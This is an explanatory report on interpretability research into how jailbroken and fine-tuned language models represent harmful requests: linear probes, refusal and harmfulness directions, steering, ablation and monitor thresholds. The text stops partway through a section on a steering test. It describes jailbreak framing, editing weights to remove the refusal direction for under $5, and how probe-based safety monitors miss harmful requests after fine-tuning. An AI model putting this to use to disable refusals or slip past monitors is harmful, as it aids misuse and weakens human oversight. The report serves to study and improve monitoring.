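# How Jailbroken Language Models Represent Harmful Requests Internally

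## What a jailbreak changes and what "harmful intent" means

A jailbroken language model is a chat model that answers harmful requests which its developer trained it to refuse. Its answers alone cannot show whether it still distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones, because a model that has lost the distinction can produce the same words as one that keeps it and complies anyway. Llorente-Saguer (2026) points out in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* that these two failures need different repairs. To tell them apart, researchers examine the numbers that the model computes while producing its answer. This requires access to the model's weights, so most of the evidence comes from open-weight models of 3 to 70 billion parameters and little of it from closed commercial ones.

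### From the request to the first word of the answer

Suppose a user asks for help planning to embezzle money from an employer without getting caught. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) pairs a request of this kind with a harmless one, which asks for help handling the employer's funds honestly. The two requests share much of their wording, but a chat model should refuse only the first.

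Before the model runs, software cuts the request into tokens (words or pieces of words) and wraps them in a chat template, a fixed pattern of formatting tokens that marks who is speaking. The model receives the whole conversation as a single sequence of tokens, as Hugging Face's documentation page *Chat templates* explains. A typical template puts one marker before the user's text, one after it, and a final one to open the assistant's turn. Without the final marker, some models continue the user's message instead of replying. Templates vary even between chat models built on the same base model.

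The rest of this report refers to two positions in the token sequence. The request's last token is the final token of the user's text. The template's last token is the final formatting token before the model begins its answer, which in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is a line break.

The model turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. The list that it holds for one token after one layer is a hidden state, also called an activation. A layer adds its output to the list and does not overwrite it, which is why, as *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) explains, people call the running total the residual stream. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, write the work of layer $l$ on token $i$ as two additions:

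$$\tilde{x}_i^{(l)} = x_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{Attn}^{(l)}\big(x_{1:i}^{(l)}\big), \qquad x_i^{(l+1)} = \tilde{x}_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{MLP}^{(l)}\big(\tilde{x}_i^{(l)}\big)$$

Here $x_i^{(l)}$ is token $i$'s residual stream at the start of the layer. The first addition, attention, draws on the hidden states of token $i$ and every token before it. The second comes from the MLP, a small network that works on token $i$ alone. Neither uses later tokens, so the hidden state at the word "embezzle" cannot reflect a phrase that comes after it, and the request's last token is the first position where the whole request is available to the model. The template tokens that follow are the same for the embezzler's request and the honest bookkeeper's, so any difference between their hidden states at those positions must enter through attention.

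*Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) summarises the usual account, in which early layers encode surface form such as word identity and punctuation, middle layers assemble meaning, and late layers determine what the text calls for in context. A model with 32 layers and an input of 20 tokens computes 640 hidden states before it writes anything, so anyone studying its internals has to choose which ones to read.

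After the last layer, the model converts the hidden state at the template's last token into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Software picks one as the first token of the answer, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again to get the next one. For the embezzlement request, a model that reliably refuses harmful requests assigns most of the probability to the opening of a refusal. In Llama-3 8B Instruct, refusals typically start with "I", according to *SDialog* (2025), while answers to harmless requests start in more varied ways.

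Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) note in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* that a chat model that answers directly has no room to deliberate, so it must choose between refusing and complying before the first token of its answer. A reasoning model writes out a chain of thought first and may make the choice at any point in it, so the last token of the chat template is a less obvious place to look for that choice.

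### Refusal training and two ways of undoing it

A base model has learned only to predict the next token of a large body of text. Developers add refusals afterwards. In supervised fine-tuning, they show the model harmful requests paired with refusals and adjust its weights to make each token of the refusal more probable. For Apertus-8B, an open-weight chat model, *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) lists 91,642 such harmful prompts, or 4.2% of the fine-tuning data. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) splits the typical refusal in such training data into a stock statement, such as "I'm unable to assist with that request", and a rationale that names the particular concern.

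Other methods use comparisons between answers. Preference optimisation takes two answers to the same request and makes the better one more probable relative to the worse. Reinforcement learning from human feedback first trains a separate model to score answers, then trains the chat model to produce answers that score highly. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) also consider fine-tuning on reasoning chains that justify the decision to refuse or comply.

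All of these methods evaluate only the model's output, so they don't specify how its hidden states should represent harm, or whether they should represent it at all. An aligned model (here, a chat model with refusal training and no jailbreak or further fine-tuning) has learned some internal way of getting from a request to a refusal, but the training data don't specify which.

Models are also no longer trained only to refuse harmful requests. OpenAI trained GPT-5 to give what *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) calls safe completions. The reward is the answer's helpfulness multiplied by its safety, so a partial answer that leaves out the dangerous detail can score well. Counting refusals therefore describes such a model rather poorly.

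The two main ways to undo refusal training, jailbreak prompts and fine-tuning, require different kinds of access. A jailbreak prompt rewords a harmful request or places it in a different context until an aligned model complies, without changing the model's weights. For example, our would-be embezzler might present the plan as a chapter of a crime novel. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, classifies jailbreaks as attacks that require only the ability to send queries. Fine-tuning requires control over the weights, which users have if the developer publishes them or sells fine-tuning as a service.

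Fine-tuning that weakens refusals comes in two forms. Harmful fine-tuning trains the model on harmful requests with compliant answers, usually to remove refusals. Benign fine-tuning uses ordinary data, such as general instructions or a customer's own examples, and can weaken refusals unintentionally. This may be due to forgetting, since networks often lose abilities they are no longer trained on. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (Cao, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes another possibility, that the hidden states separate harmful from harmless requests as before while the model refuses less. The refusal rate alone can't distinguish these explanations.

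The effects of fine-tuning are also easier to isolate than those of a jailbreak prompt. A researcher can give the same embezzlement request to the model before and after fine-tuning, and any change in the hidden states comes from the training. A jailbreak prompt leaves the weights unchanged but alters the text, so some of the change in the hidden states comes from the crime-novel framing and would occur even if the request were harmless.

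### Three meanings of "harmful intent"

Papers in this field often say that a model detects "harmful intent". The phrase can mean at least three things, and the experiments usually measure only one of them.

"Harmful intent" can mean the user's purpose, but the model receives only the text, and a fraud examiner and an embezzler could send exactly the same words. Yuan and colleagues label intent from the prompt alone and concede that the label can be subjective. In their example, two prompts ask for the same technical details about igniting a pyrotechnic material, and neither shows who is asking. One is worded like a neutral engineering question, and the other sounds more suspicious.

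Datasets can vary a request's apparent purpose with some care. *OpenSafeIntent* (Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) contains 115 sets of prompts, each presenting the same task with a benign, an ambiguous and a malicious purpose. *Paved with True Intents* (2026) has its automated judge consider the user's literal request separately from the underlying goal. In both, though, a reader still infers the purpose from the text.

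The second meaning of harmful intent is the harmfulness of the request as the model represents it, which is how Llorente-Saguer uses the phrase. To measure it, researchers collect requests from lists of harmful and ordinary instructions and check whether the model's hidden states separate the two groups. The harmfulness signal is whatever in the hidden states separates them. Nearly all the studies measure this signal. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues refer to the model's "belief" about harmfulness, but they define it by which group of hidden states a request is nearest to, so it is safest to read "belief" as shorthand for that.

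In the remaining sense, "harmful intent" means that the model itself is trying to bring about harm. A harmfulness signal is not evidence of this. A model has to register harmfulness in some form to refuse harmful requests selectively, so one would expect the signal even in a perfectly well-behaved model. Researchers who examine models' own conduct study different questions. One example is emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on unsafe content in one area leads to unsafe behaviour in many others. In the forum post *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, Zhao's team raises emergent misalignment as a topic for future work.

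Finding the signal in a hidden state does not show that the model uses it, though it is easy to assume so. Cao and colleagues say their own measurements capture "what the model's states carry, not what the model uses".

### Four ways the signal could be hidden

Someone who says that a jailbroken model "hides" its recognition of harm could be describing any of four situations, all of which produce a compliant answer. In the examples, a monitor may use a probe, a simple classifier that turns a hidden state into a score, and flag the request if the score is above a threshold.

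1. The signal is missing from the answer's text and present inside. The embezzler sends the crime-novel version, and the model writes a lively scene about a bookkeeper, with no refusal, warning or hesitation. Its hidden states still place the request with the harmful ones.

2. The signal is present inside, and the monitor reads the wrong layer or token. Say the hidden state at the request's last token separates embezzlement from honest bookkeeping, while the one at the template's last token no longer does. A probe that reads only the template's last token finds nothing.

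3. The signal is present where the monitor reads, and has moved below the threshold. Put the average harmless request at 0 and the average harmful one at 1, and let the monitor flag anything above 0.6. Before fine-tuning the embezzlement request scores 1. Afterwards it scores 0.5, and its honest twin still scores 0. The probe ranks the two correctly, with plenty of room between them, and the monitor raises no alarm.

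4. The signal is absent altogether. This could happen because training really did erase the distinction. It could also happen because the harm was never in the text: the embezzler asks, in a fresh conversation, how auditors choose which invoices to check. The purpose is bad, the request is ordinary, and the model has nothing harmful to represent.

The last situation is much harder to establish than the others. One successful reading is enough to show that a signal exists, but a failed reading shows only that this probe found nothing at this layer and token. The second situation would produce the same result, so the strength of any claim that the signal is absent depends on how thorough the search was.

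The four situations can also combine in one model. Fine-tuning might remove the signal at one token, leave it at full strength at a second and weaken it at a third, so which situation applies would depend on which token the monitor reads.

### Shallow monitors

A shallow monitor is a safety monitor that reads only the text, one late layer, or one token position. Keyword filters and output moderation tools are examples. Liu, He and colleagues, in *Quantifying Large Language Model Attacks Through the Lens of Model Cognition*, object that such safeguards largely ignore what happens inside the model. A probe on a single hidden state is also a shallow monitor, even though it reads part of the model's internal state. "Shallow" here refers to how little the monitor reads, and is unrelated to the "shallow safety alignment" that Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) describe in *Safety Alignment Should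 Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, which is refusal training that mainly changes the first few tokens of the answer.

If signs that a model recognises harm appear in its hidden states but not in its text, a monitor that reads only the text has to judge the content without them. That is sometimes enough, as with step-by-step instructions for fraud, which are recognisable from the text alone. It is harder when the answer is presented as fiction or when each line is harmless by itself. A monitor that reads the right hidden states could catch those cases.

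A single-position probe fails when the signal sits at another layer or token. Fixing this takes fairly little extra work, because the model has already computed the other hidden states and the operator only needs to fit probes to more of them. If the signal has instead fallen below the threshold, probing more positions may help, but the direct fix is to set a new threshold. The operator needs the modified model's scores for harmful and harmless requests to do this, because lowering the threshold without them risks flagging harmless requests, such as those from honest bookkeepers. A company that hosts thousands of customers' fine-tuned models would have to collect these scores for each model or find a threshold that works for all of them.

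If the signal is absent from the hidden states, reading them won't help, no matter how many layers are covered. The operator then has only the answer and whatever else it knows about the user, such as questions from earlier conversations. For the embezzler who asks only how auditors pick invoices, that history may be the only evidence.

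## How researchers read a model's hidden states

Most of the evidence about the harmfulness signal comes from linear probes, which multiply each number in a hidden state by a weight and add up the results to get a score. Fitting a probe takes so little compute that researchers usually fit one for every layer. Choosing the requests and interpreting a good score are harder.

### Fitting a probe at every layer

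Researchers start with a list of harmful requests and a list of harmless ones. Cao and colleagues, whose procedure is fairly typical, took 720 harmful requests from AdvBench and HarmBench, two public collections of requests that a chat model should refuse. They took 720 harmless ones from Dolly and Alpaca, two collections of everyday instructions. They fitted their probes on 432 requests from each list and kept the other 288 for testing.

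The choice of harmless requests affects what a probe can learn. *JailbreakLens* (He, Xu and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4 to turn each harmful request into a harmless one on the same subject, so a question about stealing personal information became one about protecting it. A probe fitted on such pairs can't separate harmful requests from harmless ones by topic alone.

The researcher then chooses a token position, runs the model on every request and stores the hidden state at that position after each layer. The model doesn't have to write an answer. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct has 32 layers, so one request yields 32 hidden states at each position, each a list of 4,096 numbers. Cao and colleagues stored the hidden states at the request's last token and at the template's last token. Because some of the numbers vary much more than others, they standardised each one by subtracting its mean over the requests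 used for fitting and dividing by its standard deviation.

For each layer and position they fitted a logistic regression, which estimates the probability that a request is harmful:

$$P(\text{harmful} \mid h) = \mathrm{sigmoid}(w \cdot h + b), \qquad \mathrm{sigmoid}(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

Here $h$ is the hidden state, $w$ holds one weight for each number in $h$, and $b$ is a constant. Fitting adjusts $w$ and $b$ until the harmful requests get probabilities near 1 and the harmless ones near 0. The sigmoid converts $w \cdot h + b$ to a value between 0 and 1 without changing the order of the requests, so it is usually simpler to work with $w \cdot h + b$ itself, called the "score" below.

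A probe with 4,096 weights, fitted to only 864 requests, can generally separate those requests perfectly even if their labels are random. Its accuracy on them is therefore almost no evidence that it has found a real pattern. Cao and colleagues penalised large weights, which makes such memorising harder, and they report results only for requests the probe had not seen.

Repeating the procedure at every layer shows how accuracy changes with depth. In *NeuroBreak*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) fitted probes on 3,600 examples from a jailbreak dataset and tested them on 400 others. Accuracy was lowest in the shallow layers, at 76%, and peaked at 93% in later ones.

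If researchers report the layer with the best test score on that curve, the score will be somewhat too high, because they used the test requests to choose the layer. Ermellino, Malandri and colleagues (2026), in *Safe-Unsafe Concept Separation Emerges from a Single Direction*, avoid this by picking the layer on 100 separate validation requests and testing on the rest. Their generative models are small, at 1 to 3 billion parameters. Cao and colleagues report the median over the second half of the model, excluding the last few layers, instead of picking a single layer.

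### Controls and baselines

If a probe classifies 99% of unseen requests correctly, the hidden states contain information that separates the two lists. That information might reflect harmfulness or any other difference between the lists, such as length, vocabulary or style.

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019) introduced *control tasks* as a check on probes that label words by their part of speech. A control task gives each word in the vocabulary a random label that it keeps wherever it appears, so a probe can do well only by memorising each word's label. The probe's *selectivity* is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. One reason to prefer linear probes is that they were more selective than small neural networks of similar accuracy.

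Harmfulness probes need a slightly different control task, because a request normally appears only once. If every request gets its own random label, any probe will be about 50% accurate on new requests. Researchers can instead measure the probe's capacity to memorise by checking how well it fits the random labels of its training requests. This result still depends partly on the hidden states as well as the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reran the word-level control tasks on a model with random weights and found much lower accuracy.

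Using random labels can't show that the two lists use different words, which is probably the bigger worry here. *Excess Separability* (2026), a paper on detecting benchmark questions in training data, therefore requires both random labels and the strongest classifier one can build from surface differences whenever the classes come from different collections. A common surface classifier uses a bag of words, which counts how often each word occurs and ignores word order.

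Researchers usually compare such classifiers by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen harmful request scores above a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. In *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) got 0.834 to 0.846 with a bag-of-words classifier, which uses only the words in each request. A probe that reached 0.85 on the same requests would therefore show very little about the model.

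To control for length more directly, Cao and colleagues assembled 202 pairs of harmful and harmless requests with identical word counts. Their probes on aligned models still reached an AUROC of at least 0.999. This rules out length as the explanation for the probes' accuracy, but not vocabulary or style.

Other baselines use the same requests with a different model. Belinkov (2021) notes in *Probing Classifiers* that probes can extract a good deal even from random features, so a probe's performance on a trained model needs to be compared with its performance on those. Lee and colleagues ran their probe on three base models without refusal training and got AUROCs of 0.907 to 0.944, compared with 0.946 to 0.976 for the aligned versions. Most of the separation on these requests therefore seems to come from pretraining.

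A low score may only mean that a weighted sum can't detect the signal. A researcher can try a small neural network as the probe, but Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, warn that a flexible enough probe may compute the property itself from incidental features, or even from noise. They advise starting with simple probes and being cautious when only a nonlinear one succeeds.

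### Directions and projections

The difference of means needs no fitting. The researcher averages the hidden states of the harmful requests at layer $l$ and token position $t$, does the same for the harmless requests, and subtracts:

$$r^{(l,t)} = \frac{1}{|D_{\text{harmful}}|}\sum_{x \in D_{\text{harmful}}} h^{(l,t)}(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|D_{\text{harmless}}|}\sum_{x \in D_{\text{harmless}}} h^{(l,t)}(x)$$

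The result is a list of numbers the same length as a hidden state, which one can picture as an arrow from the centre of the harmless group to the centre of the harmful one. Computing it takes fairly few examples. Arditi and colleagues used 128 requests of each kind, and Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) used 300 in *HARC*. In this report, the harmfulness direction is the difference at the request's last token, and the refusal direction is the difference at the template's last token.

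To find out how far a particular request lies along a direction, researchers project its hidden state onto it:

$$p = \frac{h \cdot r}{\lVert r \rVert}$$

Suppose hidden states had only two numbers, and the harmful average were (3, 1) and the harmless average (1, 1). The difference is (2, 0), which points along the first number. A request with hidden state (2.5, 4) has a projection of 2.5, closer to the harmful average of 3 than to the harmless average of 1. Its second number doesn't affect the projection, even though it is far from both averages. Chua and colleagues also divide the projection by the length of $h$, which gives the cosine of the angle between the hidden state and the direction. In the example the cosine is 0.53. The second number lowers it by making the hidden state longer.

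A probe's weights $w$ also define a direction, which Zhang and colleagues call the "harmfulness vector" for their probe. Projecting a hidden state onto it gives the probe's score, apart from a constant and a change of scale. But $w$ and the difference of means usually point in somewhat different directions, because the difference of means ignores how much requests of the same kind vary. Linear discriminant analysis, which Ermellino and colleagues use to compare layers, corrects for this variation explicitly. Its direction is proportional to $S_W^{-1}(\bar h_{\text{unsafe}} - \bar h_{\text{safe}})$, where $S_W$ measures the variation within the two groups. A number in the hidden state that differs between the groups on average gets less weight if it also varies a lot within each group.

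### The logit lens

Probes need labelled requests. The logit lens needs none, because it uses the model's own way of turning hidden states into words. After the last layer, the model multiplies the hidden state by a matrix $W_U$ to get a score, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary. The logit lens applies the same matrix to the hidden state of an earlier layer:

$$\text{logits}_l = W_U h_l$$

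The highest-scoring tokens indicate what the model would write next if it stopped at that layer. He et al. applied the lens to Llama-2-7B. From around layer 18 of 32, the lens produced affirmative words such as "Sure" for harmless requests and consistently produced words of refusal for harmful ones.

Researchers can also apply the lens to a direction. He and colleagues applied it to the difference between the centres of their two groups, and the harmless end decoded to "Sure" and "certain" while the harmful end decoded to "cannot" and "Sorry". The weights of their linear probe, which was slightly more accurate, decoded mostly to fragments such as "erem" and "lemagne", so the direction that classifies best need not be the easiest to interpret. A direction that decodes to "Sorry" may also reflect the coming refusal more than the harmfulness of the request.

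The lens is least reliable in early layers, where the hidden states may not be in the format that $W_U$ decodes. A variant called the tuned lens learns a correction for each layer to match the model's final prediction as closely as possible. Barez and colleagues point out that this can hide intermediate steps, since the correction may produce the final answer directly. A newer variant, the Jacobian lens, estimates how a small change in an intermediate hidden state would affect the later output. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the few closed models with results of this kind, the Jacobian lens worked best between about 38% and 92% of the model's depth.

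All these lenses express a hidden state as tokens that the model might write. They could miss a harmfulness signal that doesn't favour any particular word, so finding nothing unusual at the request's last token is weak evidence that the signal is absent there.

### Decodable versus used

A property is decodable if a probe can recover it from the hidden states, whether or not it affects what the model does. Cao and colleagues could also decode whether a request was longer than average for its kind from their aligned models' hidden states at the template's last token, with an AUROC of 0.89 to 0.94. Length presumably has little to do with whether a model complies with a harmful request. Barez and colleagues describe such information as possibly "leftover" from earlier processing.

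To find out whether the model relies on a signal, researchers have to change the hidden states and see whether the behaviour changes. The simplest intervention is steering, in which they add a direction to the hidden states while the model runs:

$$h' = h + \alpha r$$

The number $\alpha$ sets the strength. Arditi and colleagues added the refusal direction, at full length, to every token at the layer it came from. Gemma 7B then refused to list three health benefits of yoga, saying that yoga could be dangerous. Adding the direction is therefore enough to cause a refusal, but ordinary refusals may have a different cause, and a strong push may take the hidden states outside the range that the model normally produces. Zhao and colleagues use the same kind of steering to distinguish recognising harm from refusing.

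The opposite intervention removes a direction by subtracting the hidden state's projection onto it:

$$h' = h - (h \cdot \hat r)\,\hat r, \qquad \hat r = \frac{r}{\lVert r \rVert}$$

Researchers can also remove a direction from the model's hidden states. If the model then stops refusing harmful requests, something along that direction was necessary for refusal. This result can mislead, because the removal may also damage other information that overlaps with the direction. If the model still refuses, the result is hard to interpret, because the model may have a second copy of the information elsewhere. When the direction comes from a probe, the technique is called amnesic probing.

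Arditi and colleagues used both interventions to choose their direction. They computed a difference of means for every layer and every template token after the request, and kept the one that best suppressed refusal when removed and best induced refusal when added, with little other effect on behaviour. They did not consider how well each direction classified requests.

Activation patching copies a hidden state from one run of a model into another, or from one model into another. Researchers use it to test whether a particular hidden state is enough to restore a behaviour. Lee and colleagues patched hidden states from aligned models into versions of the same models that no longer refused because of harmful fine-tuning. They ran both models on the same tokens and replaced the fine-tuned model's hidden states at one layer with the aligned model's, while processing the prompt and at every step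 of the answer. As controls, they patched a model with its own hidden states, which should change nothing, and with hidden states from an unrelated harmless prompt, which restored almost no refusals.

In the fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, patching in a good hidden state abruptly restored refusals at around layer 15 of 32, which showed that the fine-tuned upper layers could still produce a refusal. But freezing the layers up to that point did not preserve refusal. When Lee and colleagues froze the first 18 layers and repeated the fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples, the refusal rate still fell from above 0.9 to 0.01 or less.

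Patching a whole hidden state also transfers everything in it, so the result can't be credited to harmfulness in particular. A narrower version transfers only the part that lies along a probe's direction $\hat w$ (scaled to length 1). To copy that part from request A to request B, researchers replace B's hidden state with

$$h_B' = h_B - (h_B \cdot \hat w)\,\hat w + (h_A \cdot \hat w)\,\hat w$$

If A is the embezzler's request, B is the honest bookkeeper's, and the model now refuses B, then the model uses the information the probe reads. This is probably the most direct way to connect a probe to behaviour, but the result depends on the choice of layer and token.

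A monitor can work with a signal that the model doesn't use, as long as the signal reliably tracks harm. But someone who wants to restore refusals by strengthening the signal needs to know that the model uses it. Barez and colleagues therefore accept probes for early detection but advise against using them to judge a model's safety.

### Frozen and refit probes

After fine-tuning an aligned model, a researcher can probe the modified model in two ways. A frozen probe keeps the weights, constant and standardisation fitted on the aligned model, and tests whether the signal is still in the same place and form. A refit probe uses new weights fitted on the modified model's hidden states, and tests whether any linear signal exists at that layer and token.

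If both the frozen probe and the refit probe work, the signal has survived in its old form. If only the refit probe works, the information is there in a new arrangement, and a monitor that relies on the frozen probe needs replacing. If neither works, these requests are not enough to find a linear signal at that position, if one exists. Results often fall in between. Cao and colleagues found that, in benign fine-tunes that weakened refusal, the frozen probe kept a median of 38% of the original separation at the template's last token and the refit probe kept 67%. Part of the loss therefore came from a change in arrangement, and refitting did not recover the rest.

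A frozen probe can keep working even when the hidden states have changed a lot. If fine-tuning adds a change $\delta$ to a hidden state, the probe's score changes by $w \cdot \delta$, where $w$ is the probe's weight vector. This is zero whenever $\delta$ is at right angles to $w$, and because hidden states have thousands of dimensions, many different changes meet that condition. Applying the probe is therefore a better test of whether it still works than measuring how far the hidden states have moved.

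Researchers studying jailbreak prompts have only one model to fit a probe on, but they can fit it on plain requests alone or include jailbreak prompts. Fitting the probe on plain requests, as in *JailbreakLens*, tests whether the usual signal is still present when a jailbreak rewords the request. A probe fitted on jailbreak prompts may pick up other differences between the prompts, including traces of the attack itself.

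### Ranking, separation and threshold

An invented example shows how much a monitor can miss while its frozen probe still ranks requests well. Suppose that, in an aligned model, scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, around a mean of 0 for harmless requests and 6 for harmful ones. If the operator sets the threshold at 3, the monitor misses a harmful request only when its score is at least three standard deviations below the harmful mean, which happens about 0.1% of the time.

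After someone fine-tunes the model, the harmless scores stay the same, but the harmful scores drop to a mean of 3.2 with a spread of 1.3. The old threshold is now 0.2 below the harmful mean, so about 44% of harmful requests fall under it.

AUROC barely registers the change. The gap between a random harmful score and a random harmless one has mean 3.2 and spread $\sqrt{1^2 + 1.3^2} \approx 1.64$, so it is positive about 97% of the time. The separation $d'$ is more sensitive. It divides the difference between the means by the pooled spread:

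$$d' = \frac{\mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}}}{\sqrt{(\sigma_{\text{harmful}}^2 + \sigma_{\text{harmless}}^2)/2}} = \frac{3.2}{1.16} \approx 2.8$$

Before fine-tuning, $d'$ was 6, so the probe has kept about 46% of its separation. Cao and colleagues call this share the *retention*, and the 38% and 67% above are also retentions. For normally distributed scores, AUROC equals $\Phi(d'/\sqrt{2})$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. AUROC is already 0.998 at a $d'$ of 4, so it can show almost no difference between a $d'$ of 4 and one of 6.

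The operator can recover much of the loss by moving the threshold to 1.4:

| | Before, threshold 3 | After, threshold 3 | After, threshold 1.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests missed | 0.1% | 44% | 8% |
| Harmless requests flagged | 0.1% | 0.1% | 8% |
| Accuracy, equal numbers of each | 99.9% | 78% | 92% |
| AUROC | above 0.999 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| $d'$ | 6 | 2.8 | 2.8 |

No threshold restores the original performance, because the two groups now overlap. To flag at most 1% of harmless requests, an operator would have to set the threshold near 2.3 and would miss about a quarter of the harmful ones.

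Scores can also shift without any loss of separation. If an update raised every score in the original model by 2, AUROC and $d'$ would stay the same, but the threshold of 3 would flag 16% of harmless requests. Shire and Kim (2026) report a similar effect from real updates in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*. In one case, the share of harmless prompts flagged rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, while AUROC moved by no more than 0.0058 in any of their main comparisons.

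Their remedy is to run stored harmless prompts through the updated model and reset the threshold so that it flags the intended share of them. This needs no new labels, and it would correct the uniform shift by moving the threshold from 3 to 5. It would not help with the fine-tuned model in the table, because that model's harmless scores have not moved. The threshold would stay at 3, and the monitor would keep missing 44% of harmful requests unless the operator also tested it on known harmful ones.

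## Recognising harm and refusing are represented separately

Given typical lists of harmful and harmless requests, an aligned model refuses nearly all the harmful ones and answers nearly all the harmless ones. A probe fitted to those lists could therefore be detecting harm, the coming refusal, or both. The difference matters for a monitor because a probe that detects only refusal would miss successful jailbreaks, in which the model doesn't refuse.

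### One direction that controls refusal

Arditi and colleagues extracted a refusal direction from each of 13 open-weight chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. The models normally refused nearly all of the 100 harmful test requests. Removing the direction at every layer and token stopped them from refusing, and adding it made them refuse ordinary instructions.

An attacker can also build the removal into the weights by editing every matrix that writes to the residual stream so that it writes nothing along the direction. This cost less than $5 in computing for a 70-billion-parameter model. The edited Qwen 14B complied with 84.3% of the harmful requests in HarmBench. The edited Llama-2 7B complied with 79.9%, but only 22.6% when given its default system prompt, standing instructions that include safety guidelines.

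These experiments show that the direction controls refusal, but they don't establish what it represents. Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that it could stand for "harm" or "danger", and cite two earlier papers that treated harmfulness and refusal as distinct. Other researchers have often used the direction to measure harmfulness anyway. For example, *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) constructs a direction in the same way and uses it as a one-dimensional encoding of harmfulness.

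Wollschläger and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, identified several directions in one model that control refusal independently of each other, so the earlier account of a single direction was too simple. They also found cones of such directions, which *Minionese* (2026) describes as infinite families of directions that can all mediate refusal. Removing one well-chosen direction can still be enough to disable refusal.

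### Four kinds of request at two tokens

Zhao and colleagues tested whether chat versions of Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2 represent harmfulness and refusal as the same thing. They started from the observation that the models refused harmful requests much less often without the template tokens that follow the request. The request's last token and the template's last token can both draw on the whole request, so something relevant to refusal seemed to happen between them.

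Their argument has three premises:

- Hidden states at the request's last token group by harmfulness, while those at the template's last token group by whether the model refuses.
- The harmfulness direction and the refusal direction are nearly unrelated.
- Steering along the harmfulness direction changes whether the model treats a request as harmful, while steering along the refusal direction mostly produces words of refusal.

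If all three are true, a model could go on recognising harm after it has stopped refusing.

To test the grouping, one needs requests on which harmfulness and refusal come apart. Zhao and colleagues used the models' own mistakes, meaning harmful requests that a model answered and harmless ones that it refused. All were plain requests with no jailbreak wrapping. The team then compared each mistake with two reference clusters, the harmful requests that the model had refused and the harmless ones that it had answered. Zhao and colleagues found that the mistakes changed sides between the two tokens:

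| | At the request's last token | At the template's last token |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful request, answered | Closer to the harmful cluster | Closer to the harmless cluster |
| Harmless request, refused | Closer to the harmless cluster | Closer to the harmful cluster |

Zhao and colleagues repeated the comparison at every template token after the request and at the last few tokens before the template. Averaging over the middle layers, they found that the request's last token was the only position where both accepted harmful requests and refused harmless ones were grouped by harmfulness in all the models.

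The result at the request's last token is fairly convincing because the models' mistakes are a hard test. Harmless requests that models refuse often contain an alarming word, such as "kill" in a question about how to kill a computer process. The signal at this token doesn't group these requests with the harmful ones, as a signal that only tracked alarming words would tend to do.

The result at the template's last token is easier to dispute. Zhao and colleagues point out that the hidden states there might still encode harmfulness, but incorrectly. In that case, the model would answer a harmful request because it had come to represent the request as harmless by the end of the template. This would produce the same clusters as a refusal signal, so the clusters can't be used to tell which explanation is right.

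The clustering shows only which distinction has more influence on the distances between hidden states. The template's last token could still contain information about harm, because attention can copy information forward from the request and a hidden state with thousands of numbers can represent both harm and refusal.

### How different the two directions are

Zhao and colleagues report a cosine of only around 0.1 between the harmfulness and refusal directions in Llama 2. A cosine of 1 means two directions are the same, and 0 means they are at right angles. Random directions in a 4,096-dimensional space typically have a cosine with a magnitude of about 0.016, so the overlap is small but probably not zero.

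Results are similar in other models. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* reports a cosine of 0.16 between the harmfulness and refusal directions in GPT-OSS, OpenAI's open-weight reasoning model. The harmfulness direction in that model separates harmful from harmless requests with a $d'$ of 5.01. Chua and colleagues found separate harmfulness and refusal directions in five model families, although the angle between them varies with depth.

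*Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) covers a multilingual mixture-of-experts model, which runs only part of its network for each token. The change in the residual stream that accompanies refusal had a cosine similarity of at most 0.10 with the harm direction at every layer. The two also differed in size and location. Separation by harm peaked at layer 9, while the change that accompanies refusal grew from a length of 2.2 at layer 4 to 81.7 at layer 18. Even at its peak, the harm signal was weak. Its standardised separation was 0.95, which corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.75 if scores are normally distributed, far below what GPT-OSS's $d'$ implies.

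A low cosine similarity between the harm and refusal directions is limited evidence that they represent separate concepts. The directions come from different tokens, and the model could store the same information in a different format at each. Even at the same token, Wollschläger and colleagues show that changing the model's activations along one direction can affect an orthogonal one through the nonlinear steps of later layers. The case for separate concepts therefore depends mostly on steering experiments.

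### The reply inversion test

Ordinary steering doesn't distinguish the two directions. Zhao and colleagues added each to the hidden states of harmless requests, and both made the models refuse. This could happen because the models refuse when they recognise harm, or because both directions simply make words like "Sorry" more probable.

They therefore designed a prompt in which recognising harm calls for a word of agreement. It takes the form "User wants to make a cake", followed by a question about whether the prompt could cause harm. The model should answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. In the examples that Zhao and colleagues give, steering has these effects:

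| Request | No steering | Harmfulness direction | Refusal direction added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make a cake | "No" | Added: "Certainly" | "No" |
| Make a bomb | "Certainly" | Subtracted: "No" | "No" |

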